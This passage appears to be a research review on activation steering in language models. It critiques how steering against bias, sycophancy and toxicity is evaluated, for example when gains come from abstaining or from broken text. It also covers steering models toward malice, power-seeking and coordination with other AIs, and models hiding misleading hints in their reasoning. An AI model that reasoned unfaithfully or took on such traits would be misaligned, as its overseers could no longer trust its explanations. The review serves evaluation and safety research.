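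A rise in overall accuracy on BBQ doesn't rule out abstention either. Parrish and colleagues found that models did much better on questions with evidence than on those without, so a push toward "unknown" may gain more correct answers than it loses. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 80% without evidence and falls from 90% to 80% with it, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. RoBERTa-Base, one of the models they tested, strongly preferred "unknown" even without steering.

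The same ambiguity affects an early success in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It found that strengthening a feature labeled "Neutrality and Impartiality" reduced BBQ bias in all nine categories tested. Accuracy may also have fallen slightly, as it would if the model abstained more often on questions that contain the evidence needed to answer them. However, strengthening a feature for multiple perspectives also reduced bias across the categories without lowering accuracy, so abstention can't easily explain both results.

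StereoSet is a useful comparison because its third option is an unrelated sentence, which caution would not lead a model to choose. Li and colleagues' steering barely changed how often models chose that option, and the preference for stereotypes rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. This may help explain why Siddique and colleagues' vectors did much better on BBQ than on StereoSet, although they had also tuned the vectors on BBQ.

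Another control is to make the model choose an answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness tests often count refusals as fairness. They removed BBQ's "unknown" option and steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model away from refusing. The model then showed stronger biases than the ordinary test had revealed.

### Disagreeing with users who are right

A sycophancy vector can appear to work through a similar shortcut. If researchers test the model only with mistaken users, it can improve its score by disagreeing with everyone. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this by having the user take opposite sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. On seven topics, such as whether tea is better than coffee, Llama 3 8B usually agreed whichever side the user took. On others it had a stable view. For example, it agreed 90%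 of the time that books are better than movies and usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so testing only the first claim would have made it look sycophantic.

Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and added the resulting vector at layer 8. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89% of its original value. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as "the Earth is round", started at 96% and fell by 14%, or by 20% in another of the paper's calculations. The vector therefore carried a general signal to disagree. A test that used only false claims would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

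Since the two kinds of agreement started at similar levels, Buchan concludes that the vector doesn't push equally toward disagreement everywhere. That may be right, but similar percentages can correspond to very different log-odds. Log-odds of 3 and 10 give agreement rates of 95% and 99.995%, which are hard to distinguish with 20 replies per statement. Lowering both log-odds by 5 gives 12% and 99.3%. A uniform push could therefore eliminate most agreement about tea while barely changing agreement about the Earth. Comparing the model's logits for "yes" and "no" would show whether the push is uniform. A random vector didn't produce a comparable gap, so the result depends on the vector's direction.

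The results also depended on the prompt. The original prompt was an instruction to act as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any steering, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Yet at half the original strength, the same vector lowered agreement with correct statements by 30% under the neutral prompt, compared with 3% under the casual one.

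These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. Buchan tried to repeat the test on Mistral 7B, but the vector barely reduced sycophancy there, so the comparison was uninformative. Kelkar and colleagues' Skeptic and Judge vectors, which are also sycophancy interventions, did pass this kind of check in a smaller test.

ToxiGen needs the same control, because in Siu and colleagues' setup a model that rejects every statement gets a perfect score. A model that has become less prejudiced should not start rejecting the dataset's benign statements.

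### When damaged text looks safe

A toxicity classifier scores only the finished text, so it rarely flags meaningless text as toxic. An unusually clear example comes from biology, where a toxic protein is a poisonous one. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector between toxic and non-toxic proteins in ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences. Adding the vector should have produced more toxic proteins, and ablating it should have produced fewer.

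Both operations greatly reduced predicted toxicity when applied to all the layers, but they also made the sequences less like natural proteins and less likely to fold into a stable shape. The edits had apparently damaged the model so badly that it no longer produced convincing proteins of any kind, including toxins. The two operations had the expected opposite effects only when applied to the last two layers. An experimenter who tried only ablation and checked only the toxicity score would have reported a success.

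This doesn't mean damage also explains the toxicity results in ordinary language models. Duan and colleagues' control with random subspaces is good evidence against general damage in their case. But random edits may not reveal damage that only a particular direction causes, so it's still worth reversing the vector and measuring text quality.

### Could one shortcut explain all three behaviors?

General caution could improve all the scores at once. A cautious model would answer "unknown" on BBQ, endorse users' statements less often and write less offensive text. Li and colleagues cite work by Buttigieg and colleagues showing that supposed bias directions can encode confidence and make models decline to answer. Buchan suggests that the disagreement vector may overlap with refusal.

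The existing results fit several different shortcuts better than a single one. General caution should improve both BBQ and ToxiGen scores, yet Siu and colleagues' steering could improve BBQ scores while worsening ToxiGen scores. Abstention hardly changed in Llama 3.2, so it can't explain the bias results there. But none of these researchers checked a single vector for abstention, disagreement and damaged text together, so a shared tendency could still explain part of the success in some models.

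### Results that change with the format

If a vector changes a behavior and not just a test score, its effect should persist when the test format changes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested this in *Beyond Multiple Choice* by steering summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

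The first three properties responded well. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a strength of 2 moved average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Toxicity rose only from 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 8-billion-parameter version, toxicity stayed low until the strength reached about 2, when the text was already breaking down, often into repeated toxic words. A classifier can give such text a high toxicity score even if the model hasn't written an abusive summary.

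Sentiment scores had the less obvious problem of counting a cheerful summary as a success even if the model had invented facts. As the steering became stronger, models made up facts that suited the requested mood, and they began to repeat themselves only at even higher strengths. A comparison with a human-written summary might catch the invented facts. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that spoiled the smaller models' summaries.

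The experimenters were mainly trying to increase toxicity in models trained to avoid it, and the unsteered summaries had almost none to remove, so the poor result for toxicity isn't evidence that steering can't reduce it. The result does show that the same method can have different limits for different behaviors, even in the same model and format.

Two measures can also overlap in only one direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the toxicity vector made summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector didn't make them noticeably more toxic. Insults are usually negative, but a negative summary need not contain insults. The first result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents toxicity and sentiment together.

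Vectors can also lose their effect when the task differs from the prompts used to build them. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built the vectors from short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, then tested them on emails and summaries. Many of the vectors had a much weaker effect on these tasks, especially on summaries. The vector for writing in the second person transferred poorly in both models, while the effect of the one for tweet style became stronger.

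Some of this loss may come from how the vectors were tuned and scored rather than from a failure to transfer. The experimenters used one judge and scale for the short questions and another for the writing tasks. They also chose each vector's layer and strength by trying up to about 20 settings on just five questions, then tested the vector on the same kind of question. The best setting probably scored well partly by luck, so it would probably score lower on any new test, even one in the same format.

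### A direction that disappeared on new questions

Luck can also enter when researchers build the vector. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied why models abandon correct answers under pressure. They asked trivia questions, objected to each answer in one of four ways and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B 43.1%.

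They then looked for a direction that predicted giving in from the activation just before the second answer. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.81. When they held out each question in turn and computed the direction from the others, the score fell to 0.53.

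A difference-in-means vector can separate the examples used to compute it even when their labels are meaningless, because each example pulls its group's average toward itself. With n random points in each group and d dimensions of equal spread, the two groups' averages end up about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart along the vector. For the Qwen model's 1,536 dimensions and 26 examples per group, that is almost 11 standard deviations. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, so the false separation is smaller, but it can still be convincing.

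The full experiment used several hundred cases per model and four checks, including a pass mark of 0.70 chosen in advance.

| AUROC | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the examples used to build the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| With whole questions held out | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, with whole questions held out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The control direction distinguished prompts that contained an objection from prompts that didn't. Its perfect score shows that the procedure can find an obvious direction, but not that it would find a faint one. Holding out whole questions matters because several cases come from the same question and have nearly identical activations. The Qwen result is slightly above the score needed to beat shuffled labels, but it comes from the best of 28 layers, so even this small excess may be due to chance.

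The experiment covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one position in the text. Larger models may have a usable direction, and so may individual attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues had more success. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try steering because they had decided beforehand to do so only if the direction passed. A vector can change an answer without predicting it, so their result doesn't rule out steering against capitulation. It mainly casts doubt on claims that a direction represents a behavior just because it separates the examples used to derive it.

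Grading was another source of error. A common shortcut is to search the reply for the correct answer, but a reply that gives in, such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", can still contain "Mars". Compared with a language-model judge, this method missed 18 percentage points of capitulation in Qwen and 24 in Llama. A steering vector that only stopped the model from repeating its old answer could therefore raise measured capitulation. An early version of the grading program also misread the judge's verdicts. It searched them for "CORRECT", which is part of "INCORRECT", and so marked every trivia answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as correct.

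The wording of the objection also changed the results. "Are you sure?" changed 50% of Qwen's answers and 38% of Llama's, while an emotional appeal changed 38% of Qwen's and 52% of Llama's. A sycophancy benchmark with only one kind of objection could therefore rank either model as more sycophantic, depending on which objection it used.

### How tuning can produce three successes by chance

Suppose a vector has no effect on bias, toxicity or sycophancy, so its scores on three benchmarks change only by chance. A standard error is the typical size of such a chance change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the probability of a gain of at least two standard errors on one benchmark is 0.02275. For three independent benchmarks, it is

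0.02275³ ≈ 0.000012, or about 1 in 85,000

Three such gains from one setting chosen in advance would be strong evidence that the vector does something. But now suppose the experimenter tries 20 independent settings of layer and strength and reports the best one for each benchmark. The probability that at least one setting reaches two standard errors on a given benchmark is

1 − (1 − 0.02275)²⁰ ≈ 0.37

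and the probability of this happening on all three is 0.37³, or about 5%.

| Choice of setting | Chance of three false successes |
|---|---|
| One setting, fixed in advance | 1 in 85,000 |
| Best single setting of 20, the same for all three benchmarks | 1 in 4,200 |
| Best of 20 for each benchmark | 1 in 20 |

Retuning for each behavior thus makes three false successes more than 4,000 times as likely as they would be with one setting fixed beforehand. The increase is smaller in a real search over 20 settings, because neighboring layers and strengths have similar effects and so the settings aren't independent. Also varying the method, the prompts or the sign of the vector makes false successes more likely.

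Held-out selection removes the problem. The experimenter chooses a setting for each benchmark on one set of questions, then reports its score on another. Because the second set doesn't affect the choice, the probability of three false successes returns to 1 in 85,000, even with a different setting for each behavior. The two sets must not contain near-copies of the same question, so Li and colleagues divided BBQ by question template.

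Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same examples they used for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make some results too optimistic. The bias is probably small, because each method had to use one strength for all its concepts, usually 500, so a lucky result on a few would hardly affect the choice.

Testing on held-out questions helps rule out scores that were high by chance, but it doesn't detect shortcuts that also work on new questions. A vector that makes a model answer "unknown" will do so on new BBQ questions too, and a search for the best bias score will tend to favor settings that exploit this. Li and colleagues therefore chose settings by how biased the answers other than "unknown" were, instead of by the published score. In seven comparisons with the default setting, the chosen settings did better in five, the same in one and slightly worse in one.

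## Do more adaptive methods transfer better?

When contrastive activation addition (CAA) fails on a behavior, the model may have no usable representation of that behavior, or it may have one that a single fixed vector can't exploit. CAA pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount, regardless of context. If a more adaptive method succeeds with the same model and test, the fixed vector was probably the problem. But an adaptive method also has more parts fitted to each behavior, so its success on many behaviors is weaker evidence that the behaviors have anything in common.

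### Matching the spread as well as the average

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) finds the smallest change to one group of activations, such as those for toxic text, that stops every linear classifier from telling them apart from another group. That change is to add the difference between the two groups' averages, which is a difference-in-means vector with a strength of exactly 1. This gives the fixed vector a theoretical justification. However, the groups may still differ in spread, and the model's later layers can respond to that difference because they aren't linear.

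Their second method is an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. It matches the covariance as well as the average:

h′ = μₜ + W(h − μₛ)

W = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

Here μₛ and Σₛ are the average and covariance of the group to change, and μₜ and Σₜ are those of the group it should resemble. If activations were single numbers, W would be the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose toxic activations average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and non-toxic ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A toxic activation of 9 is two standard deviations above the toxic average, so the map moves it to 3, two standard deviations above the non-toxic average. A fixed vector would move it to 5, far outside the normal range for non-toxic text.

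Singh and colleagues tested for gender bias by editing the activations for short biographies and training a classifier to predict each person's profession from the edited activations. The gap in the table is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession. The toxicity figure is the average highest score on non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

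| Measure | No edit | Average matched | Average and covariance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 Large | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

In Llama 2, the fixed vector hardly reduced the gender gap. Also matching the covariance reduced the gap by about 40% and left the classifier almost as accurate, so the fixed vector's failure there was a limit of that method. In a third test, on bias against African American English, matching the covariance did not consistently help.

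The gender result comes from a classifier trained on edited activations, not from text the language model wrote, so it may not carry over to a test like BBQ. The toxicity result does come from generated text, but perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model (lower is better), rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the vector and to 30.7 with the full map.

### Steering only when a detector fires

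In the toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. When they edited every activation instead, the full map lowered toxicity to 0.17, better than any of the specially trained detoxification methods they compared it with. But perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose to 54.0, compared with 24.2 when they edited selectively. The fixed vector did little harm to ordinary text either way, so selective editing mattered more for the full map, which was the more powerful edit.

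Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate that can open partway. Their method, DSAS, can be added to many existing steering methods. With CAA, it becomes

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

h′ = h + g(h)αv

The weights w and the constant b come from a classifier trained at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 ordinary ones. Nobody has labeled which words make a sentence toxic, so the experimenters train the classifier on the average of the activations over each sentence. They reduce these averages to five dimensions because a classifier could otherwise separate so few examples by chance. During generation, the gate scores each token separately. A token gets 95% of the full push if w·h + b is 3, and 5% if it is −3.

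The table shows the percentage of toxic responses to a set of prompts designed to provoke them. For every method, the experimenters used the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

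The gate removed between 23% and 37% of the toxicity that CAA had left and changed MMLU scores by less than 0.2 points. The gate also improved two other steering methods in all three models. Part of CAA's shortfall on toxicity therefore came from steering where it wasn't needed.

This breadth is mostly across methods rather than behaviors. The only other test on text used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, CAA switched to programming, while gated CAA continued the story. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, gated CAA avoided the subject by drifting into nonsense about a computer file. In these examples, the gate was better at preserving unrelated text than at improving the text it was meant to change.

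A gate may be harder to build for bias or sycophancy than for toxicity. Toxicity often shows in the words themselves, but whether an answer is sycophantic or stereotyped can depend on the rest of the prompt. A detector that recognized only agreement would also activate when the user was right. If the detector had learned nothing, it would output about 0.5 for every token, making the method equivalent to ordinary steering at half strength.

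### Choosing attention heads

Another way to limit side effects is to edit only the parts of the model that contribute most to a behavior. Genadi and colleagues had more success against sycophancy with selected attention heads than with the residual stream. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, automate the selection and apply it to toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy. Their method, LocUS, has four steps:

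1. Find about 140 words whose frequency differs most between examples with and without the behavior.
2. For each head, reconstruct its output as closely as possible from the unembedding vectors of a few of these words. The head's score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the output.
3. Keep the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average head.
4. In each of these heads, compute the difference in means s between examples without and with the behavior, and keep only the part that lies in the space spanned by up to 20 of the words.

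The edit to a selected head's output o is then

o′ = o + βPs

where P projects onto the word space and β sets the strength. The table compares LocUS with a difference in means added at every layer, which is close to CAA. Each cell gives the result without steering, with the difference in means and with LocUS. Toxicity and positive sentiment are rates, and sycophancy is a rating out of 100. The aim was to lower all three.

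| Model | Toxicity | Positive sentiment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.01 | 66.5 / 61.5 / 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.24 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.37 / 0.01 | 57.0 / 41.5 / 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.68 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 80.9 / 82.5 / 83.8 |

LocUS did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but it usually reduced fluency more. Tallini and colleagues allowed any intervention strength that at most doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text. LocUS reduced sycophancy most in DeepSeek, where it nearly doubled perplexity, from 10.7 to 20.4, while the difference in means raised it only to 11.4. The fairest comparison is toxicity in Mistral, where both methods had a perplexity of 8.2 and LocUS left a third as much toxicity as the difference in means.

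MMLU scores fell by less than one point, but this is weak evidence that steering did little harm. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) steered two models toward six traits and found that MMLU scores barely moved for five of them, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably detect the incoherence either.

None of the four methods that Tallini and colleagues tried reduced sycophancy in Llama, even though Izawa and colleagues had used one of them to strengthen sycophancy, among other traits, in the same model. The prompts may explain the difference. Tallini and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy while the prompt encouraged it, whereas Izawa and colleagues strengthened it under neutral prompts. The methods may therefore have failed more because they had to override an instruction than because of how Llama represents sycophancy.

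If toxicity and sycophancy shared a mechanism, LocUS might select the same heads for both. In Mistral, it selected 42 of 1,024 heads for each, so two random selections would share fewer than two heads on average. Tallini and colleagues don't report how many heads the two selections share. Even a large overlap would be hard to interpret, because some heads may score well for almost any list of words. Selecting heads for an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would provide a baseline.

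Izawa and colleagues provide the closest evidence on overlap. In each of their models, the same three heads contributed most to all six traits, which ranged from malice and sycophancy to humor. However, each trait had its own vector within those heads. The vectors came from contrasting instructions at the start of the prompt, so these heads might just carry instructions about any style to the response. In that case, the traits would use the same heads but be represented differently.

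LocUS also depends on vocabulary, as Tallini and colleagues acknowledge. It suits insults and film reviews, but is less suited to behaviors that don't show in particular words, such as a stereotyped choice between two names on BBQ.

### Learning several behaviors together

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, come closest to a single adaptive method for both bias and toxicity. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a vector θᵢ and a gate gᵢ for each attribute at the same time:

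h′ = h + g₁(h)θ₁ + g₂(h)θ₂ + g₃(h)θ₃

It then rescales h′ to the length of the original activation. The three attributes are truthfulness, toxicity and bias. Training minimizes a sum of four terms:

L = L_align + λ₁L_keep + λ₂L_sparse + λ₃L_orth

- L_align measures how much the edited activations for bad answers still differ from those for good answers, comparing whole distributions as well as averages.
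- L_keep adds up the squares of the gates' values on good answers, which discourages needless edits.
- L_sparse adds up the gates' values on bad answers, so that only the most relevant vectors act on each token.
- L_orth adds up the squared cosine similarities between the vectors, which pushes them toward being perpendicular.

The table compares MAT-Steer with inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that adds fixed vectors to selected attention heads, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare MAT-Steer with CAA by name. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without steering, with ITI and with MAT-Steer.

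| Model | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 / 52.7 / 61.9 | 48.1 / 52.6 / 57.6 | 51.8 / 53.5 / 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.1 / 58.1 / 64.4 | 52.3 / 58.2 / 60.4 | 56.7 / 59.7 / 62.6 |

MAT-Steer improved all three scores in both models, so improving one attribute didn't require worsening another. But these scores are accuracies on multiple-choice tests. The BBQ gain could come partly from answering "unknown" more often, and a ToxiGen score near 58% is not far above chance if each question has two options. The side effects are also unclear. Nguyen and colleagues assess fluency by how often an answer's wording is closer to a correct reference than to an incorrect one, which reflects accuracy more than fluency.

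To see what each term contributes, they added the last three terms to the alignment term one at a time and tested the result on TruthfulQA with Llama.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alignment only | 53.8% |
| Alignment and keeping good answers unchanged | 55.5% |
| Alignment and sparsity | 56.7% |
| Alignment and perpendicular vectors | 54.4% |
| All four terms, without rescaling | 59.9% |
| Full method | 61.9% |

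Sparsity added 2.9 points, while making the vectors perpendicular added only 0.6. The search for the best settings also gave the perpendicular term a weight of 0.1 and the two gate terms a weight of 0.9. So knowing when to intervene seems to have mattered more than keeping the vectors perpendicular, at least for truthfulness. The MAT-Steer paper doesn't repeat this test for bias or toxicity. A separate comparison of gated and uniform steering is hard to use because its unsteered scores match Qwen's and its MAT-Steer scores match Llama's.

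Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, go further and train one network to make every edit, following a written description such as "Be evil." During training, they mix a real activation a with random noise z:

aₜ = (1 − t)z + ta

Given aₜ, t and the description, the network learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the activation. To steer, they first follow the network's predictions backward from the current activation to an intermediate point, using a description of the current behavior. They then go forward again with a description of the desired behavior:

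h_τ = F(h, from 1 to τ, current description)

h′ = F(h_τ, from τ to 1, desired description)

F stands for following the predictions between two values of t. A smaller τ goes further back toward noise and allows a larger change.

The table gives scores without steering, with CAA and with UniSteer. The trait score averages the scores for malice, sycophancy and hallucination, which the experimenters were trying to increase. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

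| Model | Three traits | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.4 / 67.3 / 72.0 | 64.0 / 65.3 / 68.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1 / 28.0 / 77.7 | 54.4 / 56.7 / 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.1 / 80.7 / 81.8 | 85.9 / 81.5 / 90.8 |

On the three traits, UniSteer's advantage over CAA ranged from 50 points in the smaller Qwen model to 1 point in the larger one. On TruthfulQA, it improved the larger model's results, while CAA worsened them. The trait scores exclude responses that a judge rated 40 or less out of 100 for coherence, so they omit some of the damage from steering. Shi and colleagues didn't test effects on complex reasoning or long conversations. For toxicity, they only tested whether the network could recognize toxic statements in ToxiGen, which it did with 80% to 85% accuracy, not whether it could make a model's writing less toxic.

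A single network can handle all the behaviors without a shared representation, because it can learn a separate edit for each description. It trained on about 270,000 examples, which included all three traits, and the experimenters still tuned its settings for each model and benchmark. A more informative test would leave every example of sycophancy out of training and check whether a written description was enough to produce it.

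### Vectors forced apart

Some methods make steering vectors perpendicular so that they interfere less. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) does this by changing the coordinates. In one example, the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a correlation of 0.87 before the change and were perpendicular after it.

A change of coordinates can make any set of vectors orthogonal, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. For example, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we describe each activation by how much of u₁ and how much of u₂ it contains, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). But adding 1 to the second coordinate and converting back still adds (0.8, 0.6) to the activation, so any improvement must come from applying different amounts of each vector.

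Ogasawara and colleagues used the method to make a model less sycophantic without making it less warm.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The new method preserved more warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before. So perpendicular coordinates did not make the two behaviors independent.

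The same caution applies to MAT-Steer. Its training rewards perpendicular vectors, so getting perpendicular vectors is no evidence that the model represented truthfulness, toxicity and bias separately. The vectors could even act on one shared mechanism, since perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a score.

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) builds sharing into the method by giving several attributes one common subspace and a private subspace each. Performance was best when the common part made up about 20% to 40% of the total. This is somewhat better evidence because the experiments compared different amounts of sharing. Even so, a common subspace might help just by letting the attributes pool their training data, or by capturing something general such as answer quality.

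### What a flexible method's success is worth

The practical case for adaptive methods is fairly good. Gates, head selection and covariance matching all reduced toxicity more than a fixed vector did, and in the gated comparison the extra reduction came with almost no loss of general ability. It seems that one procedure can work for several behaviors if it adjusts where, when and how strongly it intervenes for each.

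We can't infer much about the model's geometry from that conclusion. Suppose a fixed vector would succeed on 90% of behaviors that have a single direction and 30% of those that don't. One success then triples the odds that a behavior has a single direction. If a flexible method would succeed on 95% and 85%, one success raises those odds by only about 12%. A method that could learn any edit would succeed either way, so its success wouldn't be evidence about the geometry.

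A method's flexibility depends on how it chooses its numbers as well as how many it uses. For GPT-2 Large, the matrix W has about 820,000 distinct entries, compared with 1,280 in a steering vector, but a formula determines all of them from the examples without using the toxicity score. LocUS edits less than 1% as many numbers as a difference in means applied at every layer, yet it chooses heads and words separately for each behavior and then searches for the best strength.

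The differences between behaviors may be the most informative results. Matching the covariance helped with gender bias and toxicity but not with dialect bias, which suggests that a fixed vector misses something in the first two cases but not in the third. Running the same comparison on BBQ and sycophancy, with and without a gate, could show whether fixed vectors fall short there for the same reason.

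## What would show that two behaviors share a representation?

Many different vectors can have the same effect on a behavior, so successful steering doesn't identify the direction that represents it. A vector that reduces both bias and sycophancy therefore doesn't show that the model represents them together.

### Why a working vector doesn't identify a representation

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for weak steering. Suppose an activation has three entries and the later layers use only the first two. The steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then produce the same output, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. More generally, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output logit changes with each entry of the activation. Weak steering changes the logits by αJv. If the later layers ignore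 a direction n, then Jn = 0 and

αJ(v + n) = αJv

If the later layers don't use n on the tested prompts, an experiment that measures only outputs can't distinguish the intervention vector v from v + n. Testing more prompts helps only if the later layers use n on some of the new ones.

A single benchmark score is even more ambiguous, because it depends only on the vector's component along the behavior's readout direction. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the vector can change in the other 4,095 dimensions without affecting the score.

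The argument is sound, but the experiments are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B toward five traits, including formality and sentiment, and scored the text with automatic classifiers. Their main test compared a difference-in-means vector v with v + r, where r was a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The scores differed by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the trait and model, and they treat anything below 0.2 as equivalent. But both interventions contain v, so the test shows only that adding r doesn't undo the steering. If v is much longer than 1, the two interventions are almost identical.

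Venkatesh and Kurapath's second test compares two vectors computed from the same activations, one using the difference in means and the other using the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, these vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They describe the vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions, but a cosine of −0.54 means an angle of 123 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

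The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because the calculation determines a line but not which way along it to point, so the cosine could just as well have been +0.54. Reversing an effective steering vector should roughly reverse its effect. If both kinds of vector worked well, about half of the arbitrary signs should therefore have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced a large difference in scores. Yet the difference was about 0.25 standard deviations or less in all ten combinations of trait and model, perhaps because neither vector changed the text much.

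A comparison with unsteered text would settle this. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behavior, but they give no effect size comparing steered with unsteered text. They plot classifier scores from a strength of 0, which is unsteered text, upward only for v and v + r, so the principal components have no baseline.

One of their tests includes an unsteered baseline, and its results count against the idea that the later layers ignored the added component. In Qwen, the formality vector v moved the next-word logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector r of the same length moved them by another 40.9. An ignored component would have moved them by about zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the effects of v and v + r were closer together than those of v and an unrelated random vector, with a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. That ratio is expected from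 geometry alone. If v, r and the unrelated vector have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, the distance from v to v + r is 1/√2, or 0.71, of the distance from v to the unrelated vector.

There is better evidence that much of a vector can have little effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether a behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They split each CAA vector into the part that most directly affects the choice between answer letters and the remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on that choice, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Two vectors with the same first part and opposite remainders would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.154 − 0.846 = −0.69, but almost the same effect on the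 choice of letter.

### When alignment and transfer come apart

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared alignment with transfer directly. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and tried to steer the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. Each vector was the difference in means between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that didn't. The questions came from BBH (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU.

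In Gemma 3 12B, the BBH vector transferred to MMLU, where it made the model mention the hint more often, even though its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the three vectors had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.46 with one another, far above chance, but steering had almost no effect on BBH or MMLU, so there was little effect to transfer.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and a model may represent the same thing in different directions at different layers. Nguyen and colleagues also compared vectors from the same layer, and found that those produced by numerical optimization were almost perpendicular to the differences in means. They describe the effects of these vectors as similar, but they measured the angles on GPQA with the professor hint. There, the difference in means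 raised the rate of mentions in Gemma by only 6 percentage points, with a 90% margin of error of 9 points, so the effects could be similar because neither vector does anything. On MMLU, all the methods produced convincing gains of 24 to 28 points, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the angles there.

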